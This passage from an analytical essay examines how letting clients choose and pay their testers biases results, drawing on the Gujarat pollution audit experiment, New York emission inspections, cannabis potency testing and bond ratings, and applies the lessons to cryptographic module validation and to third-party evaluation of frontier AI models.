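Suppose several laboratories would each give a module a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If the client knows every score in advance and picks the highest, that score will overstate the module's quality on average. With three laboratories, the average overstatement is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 21, a figure sometimes given for the number of CMVP laboratories, it is about 1.89.

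The last column of the table is for a module whose true quality is one standard deviation below the pass mark. Any one laboratory would wrongly pass it about 16 per cent of the time.

| Laboratories to choose from | Bias with perfect foresight | Bias if forecasts correlate 0.5 with errors | Chance that the substandard module passes, with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 29% |
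| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 82% |
| 21 | 1.89 | 0.94 | 97% |

The bias is proportional to the standard deviation across laboratories, so halving their disagreement halves the bias. Increasing the number of laboratories from three to 21 slightly more than doubles it. A program that wants to limit shopping may therefore gain more from clearer test methods than from fewer laboratories.

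Perfect foresight is an extreme case. Part of a laboratory's error comes from habit, such as reading an ambiguous requirement generously, and part comes from luck, such as which tester was free that week. A client can learn only the habits, from earlier products, consultants or other vendors. If its forecasts correlate 0.5 with the actual errors, the bias is half as large as with perfect foresight. If it can't forecast at all, its choice is effectively random, and the expected bias is zero however many laboratories there are. Some bad modules will still pass and some good ones will fail.

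A client that can't predict the results can get the same advantage by paying for several tests and using the best result. Bond issuers could do this cheaply, since they paid in full only for ratings they published. A vendor in the CMVP would have to pay a second laboratory to start over, which probably deters most vendors, and the first laboratory would normally offer to test a repaired module anyway. But any program with cheap, private preliminary tests encourages this kind of shopping.

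### Few testers and very large clients

Few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a market for evaluating them would have only a handful of large clients. By the simple rule above, a tester with fifty equal clients has reason to be honest if the chance of detection is above 2 per cent, but with two equal clients the chance must be above 50 per cent. For an evaluator that gets 60 per cent of its profit from one AI developer, the chance must be above 60 per cent, or above 30 per cent if the developer would leave only half the time. Few programs could detect that many faults without repeating much of the evaluation.

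Bolton and colleagues likewise conclude that a rating agency is more prone to inflate ratings for issuers that have larger bond issues or come back more often. A large client is also likely to be well informed, since after a few evaluations it will know each evaluator's habits.

Having few evaluators is less worrying in itself, because the client has fewer results to choose from and, in Strausz's model, each tester has more future business to protect. But the prospect of future business gives a tester a reason to be honest only if that business comes from many clients. A lone evaluator that gets all its work from one developer has a great deal to lose from a scandal, but it would lose just as much by offending the developer.

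In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) find that concern for its reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is always too lax with some probability, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough, because people will then believe them.

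This suggests that a firm with a broad testing business would be a safer evaluator than one that only assesses frontier AI models, because it could afford to lose an AI developer as a client and a scandal would hurt its other work. The specialists may well be more skilled, though.

New entrants may not correct a poor choice of evaluator either. Jeon and Lovo (2011), in *Reputation as an Entry Barrier in the Credit Rating Industry*, show that a "rather incompetent" agency can keep its market against more capable newcomers, who have no track record, if investors trust it to be sincere and agencies cannot charge more for low ratings than for high ones.

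### How far reputation disciplines testers

Defenders of client-paid testing can reply that a tester has little to sell except its credibility. In the model Cole and Cooley present in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, and they reject the common view that ratings lost their value when issuers began to pay for them. They accept that some distortion remains, but it arises more because issuers can withhold ratings they have bought than because issuers pay for them.

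This is a serious reply, and Strausz's model supports it under certain conditions. People must discover false results reasonably often and be able to trace them to the tester. The tester must expect enough future profit, from enough different clients, to care about losing it. Its future business must also depend on whether people believe its results.

That last condition is the hardest for the CMVP to meet. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe an alternative view that ratings are "regulatory licenses", valuable because regulations require them, whether or not they are accurate. On this view, officially recognized agencies can keep selling ratings after investors stop trusting them, and competition lowers standards. Jeon and Lovo think both views are partly true, since the evidence on how competition affects standards is mixed.

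A CMVP certificate looks much more like a licence than a bond rating does, because agencies cannot treat data as protected without the certificate. A vendor therefore has little reason to care whether buyers respect the laboratory it chooses, as long as the validation authority will accept the laboratory's reports. The laboratory instead needs a good reputation with the government's reviewers, who know its work mainly from those reports.

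*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, finds that making certifiers more liable for mistakes reduces outsiders' trust when organisations must have certification almost regardless of its terms. Making organisations liable for their own false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust. Applied to the CMVP, this would favour penalties on vendors that knowingly submit faulty modules, in addition to points for their laboratories.

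Concern for reputation can also make a tester less accurate. In Mariano (2008), *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?*, an agency may ignore what it privately knows to protect its reputation, and a monopoly agency may give too many bad ratings to projects that look good. For security, excessive harshness is probably better than leniency to please a client, but it could unfairly penalize a vendor with a sound product.

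The value of a reputation also changes over time with fees, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future, according to Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*. A laboratory that profits most from being careful in a quiet year might find leniency more profitable during a rush to meet a validation deadline, when fees are high and reviewers are busy.

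A certifier may test less than buyers would like even if nobody bribes it. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models a monopolist certifier that can both get sellers to reveal what they already know and collect new data on quality. The certifier profits most by getting sellers to reveal as much as possible while limiting the new data it collects. This is a reason for a testing program to set a minimum amount of actual testing, as the CMVP does, instead of leaving the amount to the market.

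None of these models can be used to estimate the size of the effect in a real program. In the starting example, raising the chance of detection from 13 to 14 per cent is enough to make a dishonest laboratory honest, and nobody outside the CMVP knows that chance even roughly. The laboratories do not publish what share of their income comes from their largest clients. The bias from shopping depends on how much laboratories would disagree about the same module, which is hard to measure because the normal process sends each module to only one laboratory.

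Strausz remarks that documented cases of capture are relatively rare. They would be rare if reputation worked well, but also if most false certificates were never discovered. To distinguish these explanations, we need evidence from markets where someone changed who chose the tester or repeated the tests.

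## Experiments that changed who chose and paid the auditor

In 2009, a group of economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, stopped about half the factories in a large sample from choosing their own auditors. They also sent other people to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened over the next two years.

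### Certified auditors, hired by the factories

Gujarat's High Court ordered the audits after farmers sued the state for letting factories discharge waste into an irrigation canal. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private audit firm. Its auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

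The scheme had safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. These rules were a kind of accreditation, and the three-year limit on repeat audits was stricter than anything in the CMVP.

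Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported. The board thought so little of the reports that its review was mostly a formality.

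### The new arrangement

All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment. The economists put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported. The economists had raised this money for the study.
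- Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and their colleges never audited plants of this class.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the economists calculated for each pollutant

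(auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings.

They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor who matched the backchecks exactly would score zero, and one who reported too little pollution would score below zero.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules. Nobody told the auditors there to expect this, and the results did not affect their pay or go to the regulator. The economists could therefore estimate how often auditors hired in the ordinary way passed readings that should have failed, an estimate nobody has for the CMVP.

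Backchecks are imperfect because a plant's emissions change from day to day. These changes should raise readings about as often as they lower them, but under the old rules the auditors' errors heavily favoured the plants.

### Fewer false passes and somewhat less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. In backchecks, 59 per cent did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73 per cent of plants, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good.

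| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but the remaining cluster of particulate readings below the limit shows that some continued.

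Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the auditors had known how to do the job all along. Their certificates were the same in both places, and what changed was who had hired them and who might check. (The same comparison using backchecks covers far fewer readings. It points the same way but is too imprecise to rule out no effect.)

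About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The estimated reduction in air pollution was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the overall estimate to 0.11.

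The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished, cut their pollution. When the board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for readings below one and a half times the limit.

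Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment made these changes together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately. It therefore cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without backchecks, or backchecks without random assignment, though there are some clues.

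Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. When they began to be paid for accuracy, their readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations, while readings under the old rules stayed flat. The change in pay probably contributed to this rise, though something else could have changed at the same time.

The backchecks also seem to have improved reporting on their own. Late in the study, audit firms that had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where the plant still chose and paid them, presumably because they realised that someone might check there as well. This evidence is tentative but encouraging for a program like the CMVP, which could add retesting much more easily than it could stop vendors from choosing their laboratories.

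Duflo and colleagues nevertheless argue that each part needs the others. If nobody rechecks the work, a plant can pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants choose their own auditors, auditors known for leniency still attract clients, even with some backchecks. If the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor will skip it. This argument about incentives is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

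Italy has come closer to testing random assignment alone. From 2012, a reform required municipalities to take auditors drawn at random from a large pool of experts (Barone, Conti and colleagues, *Auditors conflict of interest*). Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, finds that municipalities under the new system had persistently better budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mostly because they raised more tax. The improvement was largest where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture. These results concern municipal finances, so they are only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate, but they suggest that random assignment can have a considerable effect without the rest of the Gujarat package.

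The effects in Italy were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off, since a randomly drawn auditor may be less biased but also less well informed.

Economists can separate the effects of choice and payment more cleanly in artificial markets. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* describes one such experiment, on audits of suppliers' working practices, which varies whether the supplier chooses the auditor, pays it, or does both. The paper starts from the premise that the effect of each is still unclear. *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley, 2018) separately varies whether a manager or an independent third party hires the auditor and whether the auditor is explicitly working on investors' behalf. This distinction matters for reforms that only remove the client's power to hire, because an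 auditor with no client to please does not necessarily feel responsible to the people who rely on the report.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. Financial auditors, and probably most AI evaluators, more often interpret evidence on which honest people can disagree, so a conflict of interest can bias their conclusions without any deceit.

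*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared the public statements and private judgments of people affiliated with an interested party. The affiliation easily swayed both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective in private, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. An earlier theoretical paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), calls this process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often do not realise how far it has gone.

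If that is right, fines, penalty points and bonuses for accuracy will work better against fabrication than against slanted judgment, because people cannot easily correct a bias they don't know they have. Random assignment is more promising because it weakens the auditor's affiliation with the client. It may not remove that affiliation, because an auditor who spends months with a client can come to sympathise with it regardless of who chose the auditor.

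Changing auditors regularly does not necessarily solve this and can backfire. Piercey, a professor at the Isenberg School of Management, and colleagues simulated pairings of managers and auditors and concluded that mandatory rotation makes auditors less sceptical. Gujarat used to limit audit firms to three consecutive years at one plant, but false reports were still widespread, perhaps because a firm that had to leave one plant could find another that also wanted false reports.

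### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012, but the court that had created the scheme also had to agree, and the reforms took effect only in January 2015. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public policies and funded this one, traces this history in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Since March 2015, software has matched auditors with plants at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL, the economists' research network, had also announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the auditors' work would be double-checked.

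In 2019, however, the board's officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was going back to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

Gujarat's permanent system had random assignment and fixed fees but, like the CMVP, relied on officials to spot problems from the paperwork. The 80 per cent fall in false reports came from a system that also had backchecks, so it is not a reliable estimate of the permanent system's effect.

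Later evidence suggests that officials did not read the scheme's audit reports very closely. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report, India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Some of the auditors' air samples did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors, but samples from different days can differ for innocent reasons, so the mismatches are weak evidence about the auditors' honesty. Only six reports estimated the plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors had not converted some of the units. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports.

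The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme, but neither had adopted one as of 2019. Neither had a system of third-party auditors to build on.

The national government went further in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued its Environment Audit Rules. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random, but they also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, without explaining how to reconcile the two. They leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from payment. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so widespread backchecks seem unlikely. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal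 Mining* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the environment minister was presenting third-party audits as mandatory for industry.

Some of the same economists have since run a trial in Surat, where monitors in factory chimneys send live readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that plants that joined a market for emission permits based on these readings cut their pollution by 20 to 30 per cent. The trial tested permit trading, so it does not replicate the audit experiment, but the regulator relied less on occasional visits by auditors.

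### How far the result carries over to frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every third-party audit market, but they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Several features of pollution auditing made the reform easier than a similar reform would be for frontier models.

The most important difference is probably the agreed limit. An auditor who reports 140 milligrams of particulates when the true figure is 300 has passed a plant that breaks a legal limit of 150. Many of the dangers people worry about in AI have no such limit. If one evaluator concludes that a model would give little help to someone building a weapon, and another concludes that it would give a lot, they may have judged the same evidence differently. It would then be unfair to dock the first evaluator's pay, and hard to say which of them should get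 a bonus for accuracy.

Backchecks could still cover the factual parts of an evaluation, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it listed, how many attempts it allowed and what the model scored. That would be worth doing, because the worst problem in Gujarat was apparently that auditors had not taken the readings.

The cost of repeating an AI evaluation depends on its type. Rerunning an automated set of questions may well cost less than sending technicians to a factory, provided the AI developer has kept the same version of the model with the same safeguards. Repeating weeks of probing by human experts would cost far more, and a second team might get different results because it was more skilful or had better tools. Surprise backchecks are also harder to arrange than at a factory, where a technician can turn up at the outlet pipe unannounced. An unreleased model runs on computers that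 its developer controls, so the developer will usually know about a backcheck unless the evaluators have permanent access.

A Gujarat audit team with a full load made 45 visits a year. If each visit had an independent 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, the team's chance of avoiding one all year was about 1 in 23,000. An AI evaluator with three assignments a year would have about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding one all year. With so few results, it would also be hard to tell a biased evaluator from an unlucky one. But a regulator overseeing only a dozen or so models could backcheck every one of them, which would have been impractical for hundreds of factories.

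Random assignment also works best when many testers can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only two evaluators have the expertise to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, a developer can guess which it will get and may try to stay on good terms with both. Backcheckers without a conflict of interest would also be hard to find. The engineering colleges that did the backchecks in Gujarat had no prospect of auditing the plants, whereas most outsiders with the skill to retest a frontier model could hope to work for its developer. A government office with its own technical staff might be the best choice for backchecking.

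Evaluators may also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for longer than a year for complex audits, where learning a client's books is costly. That seems sensible for AI too, though it would give the evaluator longer to develop the unconscious sympathy that Moore and colleagues describe.

Pooled payment should be the easiest part to copy, since a handful of wealthy companies could easily pay into a fund. Setting the fee would be harder. Textile plants are similar enough for one flat rate, but the work needed to evaluate a model can vary widely, and an evaluator paid a flat fee profits from doing less of it unless someone checks.

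Finally, Gujarat's regulator was willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants. More honest reports reduced pollution only at the plants most likely to suffer such penalties. Better evaluations of AI models would therefore probably change little unless someone had the power to delay or restrict a model that did badly.

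## Statistical records from markets where clients choose their tester

In Gujarat, engineering colleges exposed false reports by repeating the measurements at the factories. Few other markets have such checks, so researchers usually look for signs of leniency in the testers' own records.

Honest differences between testers can look like leniency. One laboratory may report higher values than another because it calibrates its instruments differently or receives better products. For evidence of leniency, researchers need a pattern that such differences would not produce, such as a tester being more generous only to clients who might leave.

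### Car inspections in New York

New York State licenses garages, petrol stations and car dealers to check the emission controls of private cars. Drivers choose the station and pay a fixed fee of about $27 around New York City or $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 stations ran from 2007 to 2010.

The test fee matters much less to a station than the repair work a satisfied driver brings. Service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost about $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept half of that as gross profit. Drivers were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their car. Failing a car could also bring in repair work, but the driver was free to get a second test elsewhere.

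Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage, area and year of test. The pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, that amounts to about one failure in 80 turning into a pass. They estimate that nearby competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The first rival seems to have about three times the average effect.

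These figures cover only the leniency that nearby rivals add. A station with no rivals nearby could be lenient too, and nobody retested the cars, so the total number of false passes is unknown.

Pass rates did not rise with density at the 442 stations that had no outside customers to lose because they tested only the vehicles of owners such as utilities, universities and local governments. They also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. If stations in busy areas passed more cars because they saw better cars or learned from each other how to fix them, pass rates should have risen with density at every kind of station.

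One check uses the test's different rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that only further driving will restore. This trick was harder with newer cars, which could pass with only one indicator unset, while cars built before 2001 could pass with two.

| Group | Change in pass rate with each extra rival (percentage points) |
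|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Established stations | +0.073 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | Not distinguishable from zero |

Older cars also fail more often, which gives a lenient station more failures to overlook and could explain part of the difference between old and new cars. If the rule explains most of the difference, then a small tightening of the procedure nearly eliminated the effect of competition for two-thirds of the cars tested, which supports the CMVP's practice of spelling out each step for its testers.

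New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few loyal customers and could not cut prices, and about three-quarters of them closed within two years. The CMVP's pause on new laboratories may therefore help slightly to keep testing strict, whatever its effect on waiting times.

Competition also seems to reduce the share of very strict testers. Among stations with no rival nearby, 10.9 per cent were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 9.1 per cent of stations with a rival nearby.

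State oversight did not eliminate the problem. In 2010 New York's motor vehicle department conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The study's main weakness is that stations choose where to open and may prefer places that differ in ways the data do not capture. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively prove cause and effect. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that would apply to ordinary cars but not luxury ones, and to public stations but not fleet stations.

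### Cannabis potency in Washington and Nevada

US states that allow cannabis sales generally require growers to have their products tested by licensed private laboratories, which the growers choose and pay. The laboratories check for contaminants such as mould and pesticides, and measure the percentage of THC, the main intoxicating compound. Stronger cannabis sells for more, so growers want a high THC result.

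For *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*, Jikomes and Zoorob (2018) obtained about 304,000 test results from June 2014 to May 2017. Among the six largest laboratories, the median THC content of ordinary high-THC flower ranged from 17.7 per cent at Confidence Analytics to 23.2 per cent at Peak Analytics. A large gap remained when they compared products with the same grower and strain name and adjusted for the date.

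This gap alone does not prove that anyone was lenient. Peak Analytics also reported the highest levels of CBD, another cannabis compound, and the highest THC in concentrates. A badly calibrated instrument could produce the same pattern. Growers choose the strain names, so two batches with the same name may be quite different plants. Jikomes and Zoorob think differences in testing methods are the likely cause, though they also call the results consistent with deliberate inflation. Independent measurements of flower in Seattle averaged about 19 per cent THC, closer to the stricter laboratories' results.

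*The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) better separates the two explanations by comparing how often results fell just above and just below 20 per cent THC, using about 143,000 products from Washington and 55,000 from Nevada. Many shops would not stock flower below that threshold, which has no biological meaning. An instrument that reads too high would shift all of a laboratory's results upward, but it would not make them pile up just above 20 per cent.

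| Tests | Increase in frequency at the 20% line |
|---|---|
| All Nevada laboratories, 2017–2020 | 43% |
| All Washington laboratories, 2014–2017 | 17% |
| Two Washington laboratories suspended for irregularities | 47% |
| Washington's largest laboratory | 1% |
| The two suspended laboratories, growers that also used the largest one | 52% |
| The largest laboratory, growers that also used the suspended ones | 2% |

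The last two rows are the most informative because they cover the same growers. Results from one set of laboratories clustered at convenient values, while results from the other were spread smoothly, so the growers' plants are unlikely to have caused the clustering.

The largest laboratory is also good evidence that payment by clients does not always lead to leniency. Growers chose and paid it, and many knew other laboratories well enough to compare, yet it showed no sign of favouring the 20 per cent line. It tested more flower than any competitor.

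Zoorob's method would miss a laboratory that added two points to every result. It could also wrongly suggest manipulation if growers had batches retested until an honest result happened to exceed 20 per cent, although it is unclear why they would do this only at certain laboratories. The method needs thousands of results around a known threshold, so with a few dozen evaluations of frontier AI models a year, a similar analysis would detect very little.

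### Where the growers went

Some evidence suggests that growers moved toward laboratories that reported higher THC. Cannabis Science and Technology's *Result Manipulation* (2025) describes an analysis by Jeff Rawson, president of the Institute of Cannabis Science. Among Washington laboratories with discrepant practices, those that reported above-average THC gained market share each month, though regulators eventually shut down some of them.

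Yasha Kahn, co-founder of the testing company MCR Labs, says clients in Massachusetts threatened to leave unless the company matched a rival's higher potency results. Executives at SC Labs and PSI Labs told Cannabis Business Times that they refuse such requests and lose clients as a result. Laboratories told Erickson, a reporter for the chemistry magazine C&EN, that some competitors also overlook mould and pesticides.

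All these companies have an interest in accusing their rivals. But their accounts also describe client-paid testers that stayed strict to their own disadvantage, and market data like those Rawson used do not depend on the companies' claims.

The apparent errors change direction with the client's interest, which is perhaps more persuasive because a single calibration error would not favour high results for one client and low results for another. Mississippi bans cannabis flower above 30 per cent THC. In records Kahn obtained from 20 states through public records requests, the number of results at one Mississippi laboratory drops sharply above 30 per cent, while the results at another form an ordinary bell curve. Some hemp producers, who must keep their products below 0.3 per cent THC under federal law, reportedly look for low readings.

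Kahn's Mississippi records also cover *Aspergillus*, a mould. One laboratory found it in none of 1,636 samples, another in 0.23 per cent of 2,151, and a third in 2.5 per cent of 320. At the third laboratory's rate, the first would have found it in about 41 samples. However, the third laboratory's rate is based on only eight positive samples, and its clients' plants may have had more mould.

Researchers have also bought or collected products and retested them. *Result Manipulation* summarises *Uncomfortably high*, a 2023 paper on 23 samples from ten Colorado dispensaries. On average, the THC content was 23 per cent below the lowest figure on the label. *Commercial cannabis product testing* also found that Colorado labels overstated THC, and attributes this partly to market incentives.

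*Can weed labels be trusted?* (2025), from the University of Colorado Boulder, reports a milder result. The average difference between label and test was about 2 per cent, and only four concentrate products had inaccurate labels, though one flower product labelled at 24 per cent THC contained 16 per cent. These averages may be closer than they look, because the 2 per cent could mean percentage points of THC, which would be a tenth of the labelled strength of a product at 20 per cent.

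A retest can also find less THC than an honest laboratory reported, because THC breaks down in storage. An earlier version of *Commercial cannabis product testing* acknowledges this and adds that its samples came from participants in another study who might have kept them for some time. A low retest is therefore weaker evidence against a laboratory than a cluster of results at 20 per cent, which storage cannot explain.

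### Accredited laboratories in California

The cannabis market is the closest available test of whether ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation stops laboratories from competing by being lenient, but the best statistics come from places where nobody recorded which laboratories had that accreditation. In the years Zoorob studied, Washington and Nevada required some form of accreditation but did not prescribe a single method for measuring potency. Neither of the two papers on Washington lists laboratories by accreditation. Jikomes and Zoorob recommended ISO/IEC 17025 as a possible first step for states, which suggests that Washington did not yet require it.

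California's Department of Cannabis Control requires every licensed laboratory to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, follow standard procedures, and take part in proficiency testing, which compares laboratories' results on common samples. Even with these rules, four laboratories lost their permits between December 2023 and September 2024, and the regulator alleged that all four had inflated potency, according to MJBizDaily's *Fourth California marijuana testing lab loses license as crackdown continues* (2024). ProForma Labs had reported 24 per cent THC in a batch of flower that the state measured at 16 per cent.

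The allegations went beyond generous readings. The director of Verity Analytics allegedly cleared samples for pesticides by looking at the instrument's chart, without any scientific criteria. According to MJBizDaily's *California regulators revoke marijuana testing lab license over fake results*, the regulator accused California Cannabis Testing Labs of deliberately faking records and adjusting equipment so that it could not detect certain solvents and pesticides.

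It is less certain that all four had complete, current certificates. California Ag Labs, which kept its permit after a suspension in 2024, had been operating with a certificate that left out required tests for pesticides and mould toxins. Its head blamed the suspension on a bureaucratic mistake. An accreditation covers only the tests it lists, and clients or regulators who see the word "accredited" may not check the list.

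California requires all its laboratories to be accredited, so it has no unaccredited group for comparison. Accreditation may have kept many laboratories competent and some honest. But if it was supposed to prevent leniency, four licence losses in a market of 37 laboratories are a poor record, and the regulator found the violations through its own inspections and retests.

That enforcement began in earnest in September 2023. The regulator warned laboratories about inflated results and started retesting products from shop shelves, as MJBizDaily's *California warns labs to accurately report cannabis testing results* (2023) reported. From January 2024, it required every laboratory to use the same method to measure THC. About two-thirds of the laboratories could not test flower at the start of that year because they had not met the new standards. By September, the number of laboratories with active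 permits had fallen from 37 to 27.

Labelled THC levels then dropped noticeably, according to *Result Manipulation*. The state introduced the standard method only months after the retests began, so either change could explain the drop. The method also covers only potency, so it does not address overlooked mould. Technology Networks' *What is lab shopping and how can the cannabis industry tackle it?* quotes a laboratory executive who told the outlet Analytical Cannabis that the method was not ready and all the laboratories opposed it. Some of that opposition may have been technically sound, since a mandatory method can be worse than the one a good laboratory already uses.

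Accreditation has also drawn criticism. A draft resolution for the Santa Cruz County Board of Supervisors asked California to require accreditation from the state's own environmental laboratory program by March 2026.

### When the backcheck is worse than the test

In April 2025, California suspended BelCosta Labs, one of its busiest cannabis laboratories, over allegations that included inflating potency results and passing contaminated products. An administrative judge found in July 2026 that the state had not proved the allegations, according to MJBizDaily's *California cannabis regulators' fraud case against testing lab unravels* (2026).

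The retests were the weak part of the evidence. An official put the samples in a non-sterile bag inside a backpack and drove them away in the boot of a car, and they then spent 25 days in a police evidence locker without temperature control. Heat and air can change THC content, and poor handling can introduce mould. The state also waited months before testing for mould.

The judge did uphold some lesser violations, such as employing a technician without the right credentials, and ordered a probationary licence. The regulator had 100 days to accept, change or reject the order. By then BelCosta had sold its equipment, and its chief executive did not expect it to reopen.

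An honest laboratory can therefore lose its business because of a careless state retest. The ruling does not clear the four laboratories that lost their permits earlier, but the figures against them also came from state retests, so those figures deserve some caution.

Other states vary widely in how much they recheck laboratories' results. Missouri's random testing found *Aspergillus* in pre-rolled joints and led to a recall in September 2026 (Rivas, 2026, *Missouri Marijuana Officials Announce Recall Of Pre-Rolled Joints Following Mold Testing Results*). Massachusetts suspended a testing laboratory for the first time in mid-2025, alleging a pattern of inaccurate yeast and mould results (MJBizDaily, 2025, *Massachusetts revokes first cannabis testing laboratory license*).

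Colorado has been slow to introduce random testing of products on shelves, according to *We Tested Vapes in Colorado for Signs of Hemp*, for which Osher and Wyloge (2026) bought products and had them tested. *Marijuana testing hampered by lack of consistency, lab shopping* (Martin, 2026) reports that Oklahoma authorised a state laboratory in 2023 to check the private laboratories, but that it was still not fully accredited three years later. Oklahoma still has complaints about inconsistent results and growers shopping for favourable potency numbers.

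### Bond ratings after the issuer began to pay

Cannabis growers have always paid their testers in these markets, so the records cannot show what would happen if someone else paid. Bond ratings offer a comparison, because Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

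*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P's change, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in bond safety would not explain why the gap closed.

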